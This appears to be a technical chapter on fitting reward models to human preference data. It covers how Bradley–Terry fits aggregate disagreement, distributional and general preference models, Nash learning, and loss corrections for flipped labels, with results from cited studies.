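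The fitted reward model can rank items differently from their average values even when the majority always agrees with the averages. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, 60% of people value item X at 10 and the rest value it at 0. 90% value item Y at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values item Z at 2. The averages are 6 for X, 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z, and in each pair a majority prefers the item with the higher average. But Y's Borda count is 0.60 and X's is 0.57 (counting an item's comparison with itself as half a win), so the fitted model ranks Y first.

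No other loss can reliably recover the averages from comparisons alone. Suppose half of people prefer answer A and half prefer answer B. The labels are the same whether switching from B to A gives the first half 3 points more and the second half 1 point less, or the first half 1 point more and the second half 3 points less. The switch raises the average by 1 point in the first case and lowers it by 1 point in the second.

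An item's Borda count equals its average percentile across people's rankings, so very strong preferences count for little more than mild ones. This is bad for the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model output a distribution of scores for each item instead of one number. In one version, the network outputs a mean and a variance, and the predicted probability is

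P(A beats B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The loss is still cross-entropy. Another version outputs probabilities for ten possible scores.

The first version can match the choices between the three stories almost exactly. It gives A a wide distribution, because people disagree about it, and gives B and C narrow ones. A has the highest mean, but a developer who prefers a safe story to a divisive one can rank the stories by a low quantile, such as the score that a story exceeds 99% of the time, which puts B first.

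The researchers tested this on Anthropic's dataset, where some labels record which answer is more helpful and others which is less harmful. The prompts often reveal which criterion the labelers used, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other one. They then scored 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one.

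| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten possible scores, both, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten possible scores, both, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When answers were ranked by their mean scores, the new model preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did, so the improvement came from the cautious ranking. That ranking penalizes any answer people disagree about, even if only about its length. The relabeling also created an unusually sharp conflict, so the benefit may be smaller on ordinary data.

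The distributions can also show that hidden context exists. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between items explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could notice such a low figure without knowing what the labelers disagreed about.

### Cycles

In the mean-and-variance version, the item with the higher mean wins more than half the time, so the model can't represent a cycle. A population can produce one even if every person has a coherent ranking. Suppose a third of people rank the stories A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time.

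Each story wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three have the same total. Cross-entropy therefore gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. The average loss is log 2, or 0.693. A model that predicted the true frequencies would reach

−(2/3) log(2/3) − (1/3) log(1/3) = 0.637.

A single score cannot close this gap, however much data is collected. The fitted scores are the same as they would be if everyone had chosen by coin toss, so a developer who looks only at the scores would conclude that people have no preference among the stories.

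### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The fit can also go wrong with a single, consistent person if the formula misdescribes how that person chooses. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people look at how good the agent's decisions were. They measure this by regret. In a task without chance events,

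regret = value at the start − (reward during the clip + value at the end),

where the value of a state is the most reward the agent could still collect from there. A clip of perfect play has zero regret. The probability of preferring the first clip is σ(second clip's regret − first clip's regret), and the loss stays the same.

Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, and people compare a clip of two steps toward the goal with a clip of two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0, and the second has a regret of 4 because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what they would do.

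If people judge by summed reward, their labels may not determine the goal of the task. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted preferences between clips of equal length. But adding 2 in this example turns the penalty of one point per step into a gain of one point, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Knox and colleagues report that this problem was dramatic in their own experiments. Regret-based choices rule out the wrong reward, because adding the constant changes which decisions are good.

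Under the summed-reward model, some random error in people's choices can be useful. For example, a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 is better than a safe option worth 0 if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. People who never err would prefer a clip of a win to the safe option, and the safe option to a clip of a loss, so their labels would be the same for either prize. If people err more often when outcomes are close in value, the frequency of their errors shows how far apart the outcomes are.

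Knox and colleagues tested the summed-reward and regret models of preference with a game in which a van delivers goods on a grid. They taught people the rules and the rewards, stated in dollars, and kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people who understood the task. On held-out preferences, the average loss was 0.69 for a 50/50 guess, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. Reward models based on regret led to a near-optimal policy more often when there were fewer than about 100 labels, but both kinds always did when there were about 180 or more.

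The regret model is harder to use because computing regret requires knowing the best possible play under the learned reward, which keeps changing during training, so the researchers had to approximate it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler to learn with. The distinction mostly disappears for chatbots, because the two models make the same predictions when comparing complete answers to the same prompt, which start from the same point and leave no further reward to collect.

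### Misjudging what the agent can do

The regret model assumes that people imagine an agent acting perfectly after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A labeler who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, but an imperfect agent trained on that preference may drive off the edge. The paper's model instead assumes that labelers imagine the agent acting as they expect it to.

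The researchers simulated this on a small grid with cliffs, using agents that took random actions a fixed share of the time. When an agent acted randomly half the time, labels made as if it had perfect control gave an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels that accounted for the correct amount of randomness. But when an agent acted randomly 10% of the time, the labels made as if it had perfect control did better (3.11 against 1.47).

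They also showed people a video of a simulated self-driving car that either drove safely or crashed. Everyone then compared clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crash favored caution more than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people per group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Still, if a video can change people's choices, labels collected early in training may partly reflect the agent's poor performance at that stage.

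### People of unequal reliability

The standard formula assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Suppose instead that the log-odds of a person's choice are k times the true score gap, with a larger k for more careful people. If half the labelers are careful and half guess (k = 0), and both groups label the same pairs, the combined labels look like the careful group's labels with 25% flipped at random, so the order of the items is preserved.

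The fit can reverse the order of the true scores if different people label different pairs. Suppose the true scores are 2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for C. Careful people with k = 3 compare A with C, and A wins 95% of the time. Less careful people with k = 1 compare B with C, and B wins 88% of the time. With C fixed at 0, the fit gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2, even though everyone agrees that B is better than A and both groups usually choose correctly. A developer could create this problem by sending some kinds of prompts to experts and others to crowdworkers.

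Estimating a separate k for each person would fix this example. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this objection to their argument and reply that extra noise parameters don't distinguish a person with no opinion from one whose choices depend on irrelevant wording. Adjusting for each person's noise also doesn't correct for bias in one direction, such as the less consistent raters' lower harm ratings.

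### Comparing two answers directly

A developer can keep the cross-entropy loss without giving each answer a single score. A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and both answers as input and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. With enough data and a flexible network, it would learn the true preference frequency for each pair, including pairs in a cycle. Munos and colleagues point out that its ideal predictions also don't depend on how often each pair appears in the data. In practice, though, it will be less accurate on rare kinds of pairs.

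The number of predictions grows quickly with the number of answers. Comparing every pair among 64 answers takes 2,016 predictions, whereas scoring them with a reward model takes only 64. The prediction for a pair can also change if the two answers swap places in the input. Shuffling their order during training reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a general preference model, which gives each answer a short list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, each answer has two numbers, u and v, and the log-odds that A beats B are

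u(A) × v(B) − v(A) × u(B).

Swapping the answers only reverses the sign. If v is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes u(A) − u(B), which is the Bradley–Terry model. The formula can also represent a cycle. If the (u, v) pairs of three answers are evenly spaced points on a circle, each answer beats the next by the same margin, and with a circle of the right size it does so exactly two thirds of the time. Longer lists of numbers for each answer can represent more complicated patterns, and the network still processes each answer only once.

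To test this, the researchers built datasets with deliberate cycles. In one, honest answers beat truthful ones, truthful answers beat helpful ones, and helpful answers beat honest ones. The general model got 100% of the test pairs right, and Bradley–Terry models got between 50% and 63%. Any ranking gets at least one pair in a three-way cycle wrong, so no single score could have done much better than 67%.

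The benefits on ordinary data are less clear. With a base model of 2 billion parameters, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 74.9% to 82.3%, but with 8 billion parameters it rose only from 90.6% to 91.9%. Both gains are for whichever list length scored best on the test. Each pair in RewardBench has a single winner, so the ability to represent cycles probably doesn't explain these gains.

Zhang and colleagues also trained language models with the two kinds of preference model. After three rounds, the language models trained with the general model beat GPT-4-turbo more often than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all four comparisons, but less often in all four after a correction for answer length. In one comparison, their answers averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for Bradley–Terry. Part of the general model's advantage therefore seems to come from longer answers.

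### Nash learning from human feedback

Without a single score, there is no reward for the policy to maximize. Munos and colleagues instead set up a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. They look for a Nash equilibrium, which in this game is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three-way cycle, that policy gives each answer a third of the time.

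Munos and colleagues argue that this reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a reward model does. If one of the three groups becomes slightly smaller, the equilibrium changes only slightly. A reward model would give one answer a tiny lead, and a policy that only maximized reward would then always choose that answer. In practice, this difference is much smaller, because the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model keeps the policy from responding much to a tiny lead.

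The equilibrium can also serve minorities worse than the Borda count does. In the example with the 55% majority, A beats both other stories, so the equilibrium policy always chooses A, which 45% of people rank last. The fitted reward model would score B highest, which nobody ranks last.

Finding the equilibrium takes extra work because the opponent has to change along with the policy. If the policy trains only against its latest copy, it can circle the equilibrium without settling. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, uses a blend of the current policy and the original language model as the opponent. They prove that, in a simplified setting with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps. Nash-MD doesn't require storing earlier policies, but each update needs answers from both the policy and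 its opponent, and a prediction from the preference model.

In a summarization experiment judged by the language model PaLM 2 Large, the best Nash-MD policy beat ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time. The choice of training opponent mattered a great deal, since a policy trained only to beat the original language model won 14.8% of its comparisons with RLHF. Munos and colleagues do not claim that their method is better, because the two approaches used separately trained models of people's preferences, and the quality of those models could explain the result.

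### Where one score is enough

A single score works well when one answer is clearly better. Majority rule, the Borda count and the Nash equilibrium all put A first if nearly everyone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the standard model as a reasonable approximation in many such cases, provided people also understand the question the same way and can express their views without distortion.

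A single score is also convenient because best-of-N needs only one score per answer and reinforcement learning has a fixed target. Cycles alone would be a weak reason to give this up, since we can't tell from the usual datasets how often people's preferences contain them. Steady disagreement is a stronger reason for concern because it is common in the datasets that record individual labels and can change which answer scores highest even without cycles.

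## Correcting the loss for a given error rate

A developer who knows the flip rate ε can change the loss to allow for it. The usual choices are label smoothing, the unbiased correction and the mixture correction, which look similar but can have opposite effects. They are easiest to compare in terms of m, the score gap in favor of the recorded winner, which is negative when the reward model ranks a pair against its label. The ordinary cross-entropy loss for one label is

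ℓ(m) = −log σ(m).

Reversing the label changes the loss from ℓ(m) to ℓ(−m), which equals ℓ(m) + m. Label smoothing and the unbiased correction therefore each add only a multiple of m to the ordinary loss.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε and a label of 0 with ε. The loss becomes a weighted average of the losses for the two possible labels:

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + εm.

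The extra term penalizes large gaps in favor of the recorded winner. If a pair has only one label, ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap grows, but the smoothed loss with ε = 0.1 reaches its minimum at m = log 9 (about 2.20), where the predicted probability is 90%. Eric Mitchell proposed this loss for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO.

Smoothing adds to the effect of flips instead of undoing it. Flips move the observed frequencies towards one half, and smoothing moves the fitted probabilities further in the same direction. With 10% flips, ordinary cross-entropy shrinks a true gap of 4 to 2.05, and smoothing shrinks it further, to 1.44. Smoothing is useful mainly because it stops the model from becoming too confident about any single label.

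### The unbiased correction

The unbiased correction uses a new loss L whose average over possible flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. Suppose for a moment that m is the gap in favor of the item the person really chose. The dataset records that item as the winner with probability 1 − ε and the other item with probability ε, so L has to satisfy

(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = ℓ(m).

The same equation must hold with m and −m exchanged. Solving the two equations for L(m) gives

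L(m) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε).

With enough labels for every pair, training with this loss gives the same scores as training on correct labels would, so if the true gap between two scores is 4, the model also learns a gap of 4.

The extra term has the opposite sign from the one in label smoothing, so *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) treats this kind of correction as label smoothing with a negative rate. At ε = 0.1, smoothing lowers the target for the recorded winner from 1 to 0.9, while the unbiased correction raises it to 1.125 and lowers the loser's target from 0 to −0.125. These targets can't be probabilities, but their average is correct. If everyone prefers A to B and 10% of the labels are flipped, the average target for A is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1. The average would be 0.9 with the ordinary labels and 0.82 with the smoothed ones.

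A target above 1 also means that the loss on a single label has no lower bound. As m grows, ℓ(m) approaches zero but −εm/(1 − 2ε) keeps falling. At ε = 0.1, the loss is about −2.5 at a gap of 20 and −12.5 at a gap of 100. Contradicting labels normally keep the gap finite, because their loss rises by 1.125 for each point of gap while the loss on an agreeing label falls by only 0.125. But if A happens to win 19 of 20 comparisons, the agreeing labels lower the total loss faster than the contradicting one raises it, and the best gap is infinite. In a dataset with one label per pair, the best gap is infinite for every pair, so the correction relies on the same safeguards as ordinary cross-entropy does with unanimous labels.

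### The mixture correction

The mixture correction leaves the labels alone and changes the prediction. It applies the flip formula to the model's probability and then takes the usual negative logarithm:

loss = −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)].

The mixture correction is maximum likelihood for labels that flip at rate ε. With enough labels, the expression in brackets matches the observed frequency of each choice, so σ(m) matches the frequency before any flips. The mixture correction therefore converges to the same scores as the unbiased correction. However, its loss on a single label is bounded on both sides, between 0.105 and 2.303 at ε = 0.1.

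Christiano and colleagues applied this correction in their robot and Atari experiments by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would match the person's preference anyway, so the predicted probability is 0.9σ(m) + 0.05, which is the mixture with ε = 0.05. They reasoned that people have some constant chance of making a mistake, which doesn't shrink to zero even when one clip is far better than the other.

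Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the mixture loss. They call both biased because neither, averaged over label flips, equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, prove that the mixture loss nevertheless has its minimum in the same place as the ordinary loss on correct labels. They call the mixture loss the "forward" correction and the unbiased loss the "backward" correction.

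### How strongly each label pushes

The slope of the loss sets how hard a label pushes the gap, and a negative slope pushes it towards the recorded winner. The slopes at ε = 0.1 are:

| Gap m for the recorded winner | Cross-entropy | Smoothing | Unbiased | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.993 | −0.893 | −1.118 | −0.050 |
| −2 | −0.881 | −0.781 | −1.006 | −0.430 |
| 0 | −0.500 | −0.400 | −0.625 | −0.400 |
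| 2 | −0.119 | −0.019 | −0.244 | −0.104 |
| 5 | −0.007 | +0.093 | −0.132 | −0.006 |

Smoothing shifts every slope by +0.1, and the unbiased correction shifts every slope by −0.125. The mixture differs most when the model strongly disagrees with the label. At m = −5, the model gives the recorded winner a 0.7% chance of being preferred, so the label is much more likely to come from a flip than from a surprising choice. Given the model's scores and the 10% flip rate, the probability that the person chose the recorded winner is 5.7%. The mixture uses that probability as its target, so the push is 0.057 − 0.007 = 0.050.

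The drawback is that the model may be wrong, rather than the label. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but early in training the model scores A five points lower. With 10% of labels flipped, the average push towards A is 0.993 under the unbiased correction, exactly as it would be with correct labels. Under the mixture it is 0.045, about 22 times weaker. The unbiased loss, unlike the mixture loss, is also convex like ordinary cross-entropy, so in a model with fixed features, gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

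Despite this, the mixture tends to do better in practice. It beat the unbiased correction in Patrini and colleagues' image and text classification experiments. *Label Noise* (2023) also reports that forward corrections generally perform slightly better and are more widely used, although their guarantees are somewhat weaker.

Both corrections rely on averaging over many labels, so smoothing can do better when there are few. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) considers a network that memorizes its training examples. If an example's only label is wrong, a corrected loss leads the network to memorize the wrong answer with full confidence, whereas smoothing keeps it less than fully confident. Preference pairs usually have one label each, so the best method depends on how much the reward model generalizes across pairs and how much it memorizes them.

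### From classification to preferences

The unbiased correction comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013), which covers binary classification of single items. Its error bound contains a factor proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) when both classes have the same flip rate. In one synthetic test, the paper's methods were more than 88% accurate with 40% of the training labels wrong.

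The two classes can also have different flip rates, as when labelers for a spam filter might mislabel spam more often than ordinary mail. Preferences are simpler because the order of items in a pair is arbitrary. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that unequal rates for the two positions reduce to a single rate. If the order is random, and labelers wrongly reject the first item 15% of the time and the second 5% of the time, each item has a flip rate of 10%.

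Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied the unbiased correction to DPO and called the result robust DPO. The correction removes the distortion but can't restore the lost information, and they prove that, in a simplified model, training still needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without flips. The correction also makes the loss on each label noisier. Flips give the ordinary loss a standard deviation of |m|√(ε(1 − ε)), and the correction multiplies this by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is five at a flip rate of 40%.

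They tested it by training GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs in which one review clearly scored higher, and trained on 10,000 of them with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO averaged a reward of 0.88. Smoothing lowered this to 0.83, while robust DPO raised it to 0.99, the same as DPO without flips. When they trained a separate reward model and then used PPO, smoothing raised the reward from 0.78 with the ordinary loss to 0.87, and the unbiased correction raised it to 0.94.

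This was a favorable test, because the researchers knew the flip rate and had removed the close pairs. On Anthropic's comparisons, where nobody knows the flip rate, the differences were smaller. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, DPO improved on the starting model's win rate by 46%, smoothing by 39% and robust DPO by 51%. The researchers chose ε = 0.1 because it worked best for robust DPO and used the same value for smoothing, which may have put smoothing at a disadvantage.

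The most recent loss in this line has a misleading name. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose the Unbiased Reward Model loss:

−log[(exp(m) + a) / (exp(m) + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε).

The fraction equals σ(m) + a(1 − σ(m)). Multiplying it by 1 − ε gives (1 − ε)σ(m) + ε(1 − σ(m)), which is the probability in the mixture correction. The two losses differ only by a constant, so they have identical gradients. Like the loss of Natarajan and colleagues, the new loss is meant to make training with some flipped labels match training with correct ones, but it uses a different formula.

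Wang and colleagues compared it with the alternatives by training reward models and using each to pick the best of 20 answers. GPT-5 then compared the chosen answer with the default answer from the model that had written the 20. The table's figures for the two smaller models are averages over two datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and summaries of Reddit posts, each with 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels flipped. The figures for the two larger models come from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, with no added flips.

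| Loss | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen 3, 1.7B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.5% | 63.9% | 68.9% | 54.3% |
| Smoothing | 75.7% | 65.0% | 66.5% | 52.9% |
| Unbiased correction | 75.7% | 65.9% | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| Mixture (Unbiased Reward Model loss) | 79.4% | 70.1% | 72.5% | 64.6% |

The mixture performed best with all four models, which fits the earlier results from image classification. Smoothing made little difference, and the unbiased correction helped one of the larger models a great deal but hurt the other. The mixture's advantage was less consistent when the researchers trained language models directly with DPO-style losses. On the summaries with 40% flips, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model won 77.2% of the time with the mixture and 77.3% with robust DPO.

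The mixture loss's maximum gradient with respect to the reward gap shrinks as ε rises. It falls from 0.5 at ε = 0.1 to 0.10 at ε = 0.4; at ε = 0.1, the maximum occurs at a gap of about −1.1. Raising ε without raising the learning rate therefore also slows training. Wang and colleagues tested a version that rescales the loss to keep the maximum gradient at 1, and it performed about as well as the original overall.

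### Flip rates that vary by pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* uses the mixture correction with a separate ε for each pair. A small logistic model predicts ε from the two answers' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their implicit DPO rewards. It uses the pair's average and absolute difference for each, so the prediction doesn't depend on which answer won. Training first fits the logistic model to the labels using a partly trained language model, then alternates between updating the two.

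When the predicted flip rate ε exceeds one half, the label counts as evidence for the recorded loser. For example, if ε is 0.8 and the two answers have equal scores, the label pushes the score gap toward the recorded loser with a strength of 0.3. At ε = 0.5, the label has no effect on the scores.

This flexibility makes it harder to tell flips from preferences. Suppose 26% of the labels rank A above B. This could mean that people choose A 26% of the time and no labels are flipped, or that they choose A 90% of the time and 80% of the labels are flipped. Both explanations fit the labels equally well. The method can distinguish them only because it assumes that flips depend on a few simple features in a simple way. The proof that the flip model converges to the right answer also assumes that the preference model is already accurate.

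The researchers tested the method on labels they had flipped themselves. A randomly initialized logistic model gave each pair a flip probability, and they flipped every label whose probability was at least 0.8, adjusting the model to reach the desired share of flips. They then trained on the resulting labels and measured accuracy on unflipped test pairs. "HH Golden" in the table is a version of Anthropic's dataset with a much clearer difference between the two answers in each pair.

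| Accuracy with 40% flips | DPO | Smoothing | Robust DPO | ε for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Pythia 1B, HH Golden | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 63.2% | 63.1% | 78.5% |

Corrections with a single ε hardly helped, because these flips followed a pattern that a language model can learn. Separate flip rates helped a great deal, but a logistic model had produced the flips and another logistic model was used to identify them. The second model received only the lengths, which made the task somewhat harder, but real errors may be less predictable from length. Fitting the flip model early was also essential. On HH Golden with 20% flips, accuracy was between 97% and 99% with early fitting, and between 77% and 85% without it.

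### Estimating the flip rate

Developers rarely know ε, so most try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data. Natarajan and colleagues did this in their experiments, even though their theory assumes known rates. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on Anthropic's dataset and chose 0.1 based on pairwise accuracy. This metric doesn't measure the size of the reward gaps, so the best value may reflect how training went more than the true share of flips.

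Their value is much lower than the 24% error rate implied by the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, but that rate also includes close calls and differences in taste. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for this randomness, so a developer who used 24% as ε would account for it twice.

The labels for one pair aren't enough to estimate the flip rate, because a 70% win rate could come from a weak preference without flips or a stronger one with them. Very easy pairs are more informative because the worse item's share of wins is close to ε. Patrini and colleagues use this idea in classification. They train a network on the noisy labels, find the examples it classifies most confidently, and estimate the flip rate from its predictions on those examples. They found that estimating the flip rate was the main obstacle to near-perfect robustness.

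The Bradley–Terry model can also help estimate ε, because the score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. In the earlier example of three stories, A beat B in 82% of the recorded comparisons, B beat C in 82%, and A beat C in 89%. Correcting these frequencies with ε = 0.05 gives gaps of 1.78, 1.78 and 2.64, and the first two don't add up to the third. With ε = 0.1 the gaps are 2.20, 2.20 and 4.39, which do add up. This method works only if flips are the only reason the labels depart from the model. If people also disagree about what makes a good story, the estimate of ε will include some of that disagreement.

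The estimate also depends on which comparisons the developer uses. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) fits a reward to one part of the comparisons, freezes it, and then estimates the flip rate and the scale of the scores on held-out comparisons. Using the training comparisons underestimates the flip rate, probably because the model has fitted some of the wrong labels, so they no longer look wrong.

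Even a rough estimate of the error rate can help detect memorization. *Label Noise* points out that flips limit how low a model's average loss can go without memorization, and proposes keeping the training loss from falling below that limit. If everyone agreed on every pair and 10% of the labels were flips, the lowest average cross-entropy on new labels would be 0.325. A lower loss on the training labels would mean the model had started to memorize the flips.

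### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time, so the true gap is 1.10, and a flip rate of 10% lowers the recorded frequency to 70%. With unlimited labels, the fitted gap depends on the developer's guess as follows:

| Assumed ε | Gap with smoothing | Gap with the unbiased or mixture correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 1.10 |
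| 0.2 | 0.49 | 1.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | no limit |

If the guessed error rate is too low, the unbiased and mixture corrections undo only part of the shrinkage, which is still better than no correction. If it is too high, they exaggerate the preference, and a guess of 0.3 turns three-to-one odds into certainty. Every pair with a recorded frequency above 70% would also have an infinite reward gap, so the labels would no longer show which of these preferences are stronger.

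Wang and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the mixture is safe as long as the guessed error rate is at least as high as the true one. Their proof assumes that people always prefer the better answer. An infinite gap is then correct for every pair, so a guess that is too high does no harm. They argue that the unbiased correction lacks this safety. In theory it also leads to an infinite gap in the right direction, but it keeps pushing just as strongly as the gap grows, while the mixture's push fades. Their advice may suit best-of-N selection, which needs only the right order of answers, but it is riskier when developers weigh the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model.

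A good estimate of ε doesn't help if the errors favor a particular feature. In the earlier example, the longer story should win 750 of 1,000 comparisons. Suppose labelers wrongly choose the longer story in another 100. The flip rate is then 10%, and ordinary cross-entropy estimates the value of the extra length at 1.73 instead of 1.10. Correcting for 10% random flips raises the estimate further, to 2.71, because the correction strengthens whichever preference the majority of labels shows.

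Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues found signs of this in practice in *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025). They trained Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback comparisons after altering 30% of them to favor longer answers. The model's answers averaged 407 tokens with DPO, 366 with smoothing and 450 with robust DPO. With 50% of the comparisons altered, robust DPO's average rose to 472.

Robust DPO still had the highest win rate in both cases, 57% and 58%, compared with about 36% for DPO. GPT-4 judged answers to 150 prompts, and the win rates were not adjusted for length, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from longer answers rather than better ones. Afzali and colleagues also tested their own method, which learns the bias from a small separate dataset of biased comparisons, then trains the model to avoid it. With 30% of the comparisons altered, the resulting model's answers averaged 363 tokens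 and won 49% of the time.

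## Losses that tolerate errors without knowing their rate

Label smoothing and the unbiased and mixture corrections all need a value for ε, and a wrong guess distorts the scores. Symmetric losses avoid the guess, because flips at any constant rate below one half leave their best fit unchanged. With m again standing for the score gap in favor of the recorded winner, a loss L is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels add up to the same constant K at every gap:

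L(m) + L(−m) = K.

The proof is short. Let m be the gap in favor of the item the person really chose, and let ε be the probability of a flip. The average loss is then

(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = (1 − ε)L(m) + ε(K − L(m)) = (1 − 2ε)L(m) + εK.

Flips therefore multiply the loss by 1 − 2ε and add a constant. As long as ε is below one half, the multiplier is positive, so the reward model with the lowest average loss on correct labels also has the lowest average loss when some labels are flipped. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the same result for classification with any number of classes. The result holds even if the candidate reward models are too simple to match people's preferences exactly.

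Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, because its losses for the two possible labels add up to 2ℓ(m) + m, which varies with the gap m. The sum is 1.39 at a gap of 0, 2.25 at a gap of 2 and about 6 at a gap of 6. With flips, the average cross-entropy is (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) plus ε times this sum. Since the sum grows as the gap widens in either direction, flips penalize large gaps and so shrink the fitted scores.

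### Mean absolute error and its relatives

The best-known symmetric loss is mean absolute error, the distance between the label (1 or 0) and the predicted probability. For preferences it equals 1 − σ(m), or one minus the probability the model gave to the recorded choice, so it is also called sigmoid loss. Its values for the two possible labels always add up to 1. Minimizing it maximizes the average probability of the recorded choices, without a logarithm. Lambert distinguishes this objective from maximum likelihood.

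Two other symmetric losses are common. The unhinged loss is the straight line 1 − m. The ramp loss falls linearly from 1 at a gap of −1 to 0 at a gap of 1, and is constant outside that range. The table compares the slopes of cross-entropy and three symmetric losses. The last column shows Soft-TAC, a recent loss for reward models, at its usual setting.

| Gap m for the recorded winner | Cross-entropy | Sigmoid | Unhinged | Soft-TAC |
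|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.993 | −0.0066 | −1 | −0.0002 |
| −2 | −0.881 | −0.105 | −1 | −0.071 |
| 0 | −0.500 | −0.250 | −1 | −1.000 |
| 2 | −0.119 | −0.105 | −1 | −0.071 |
| 5 | −0.007 | −0.0066 | −1 | −0.0002 |

The slope of the sigmoid loss is the slope of cross-entropy multiplied by the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. At a reward gap of −5, that probability is 0.7%, so the slope for a label that contradicts the model is about 1/150 as large as under cross-entropy. The mixture correction with ε = 0.1 reduces it only to about 1/20.

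The unhinged loss tolerates flips differently. In *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) explain that labels the model already agrees with, which are more likely to be correct, keep influencing training and so can outweigh the wrong ones. The unhinged loss is also the only convex symmetric loss, apart from rescaling. Symmetry means that L(m) = K − L(−m). If L is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so L is both and must be a straight line. A developer who wants a symmetric loss must therefore choose between the unhinged loss, which has no lower bound, and a nonconvex loss, which can trap training in a poor local minimum.

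### Soft-TAC and Kendall's rank correlation

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, arrived at a symmetric loss from a measure of agreement between rankings. The trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC) applies Kendall's rank correlation to a person's choices and the choices implied by a reward function. If P pairs agree, Q pairs disagree and there are no ties, it equals

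(P − Q) / (P + Q).

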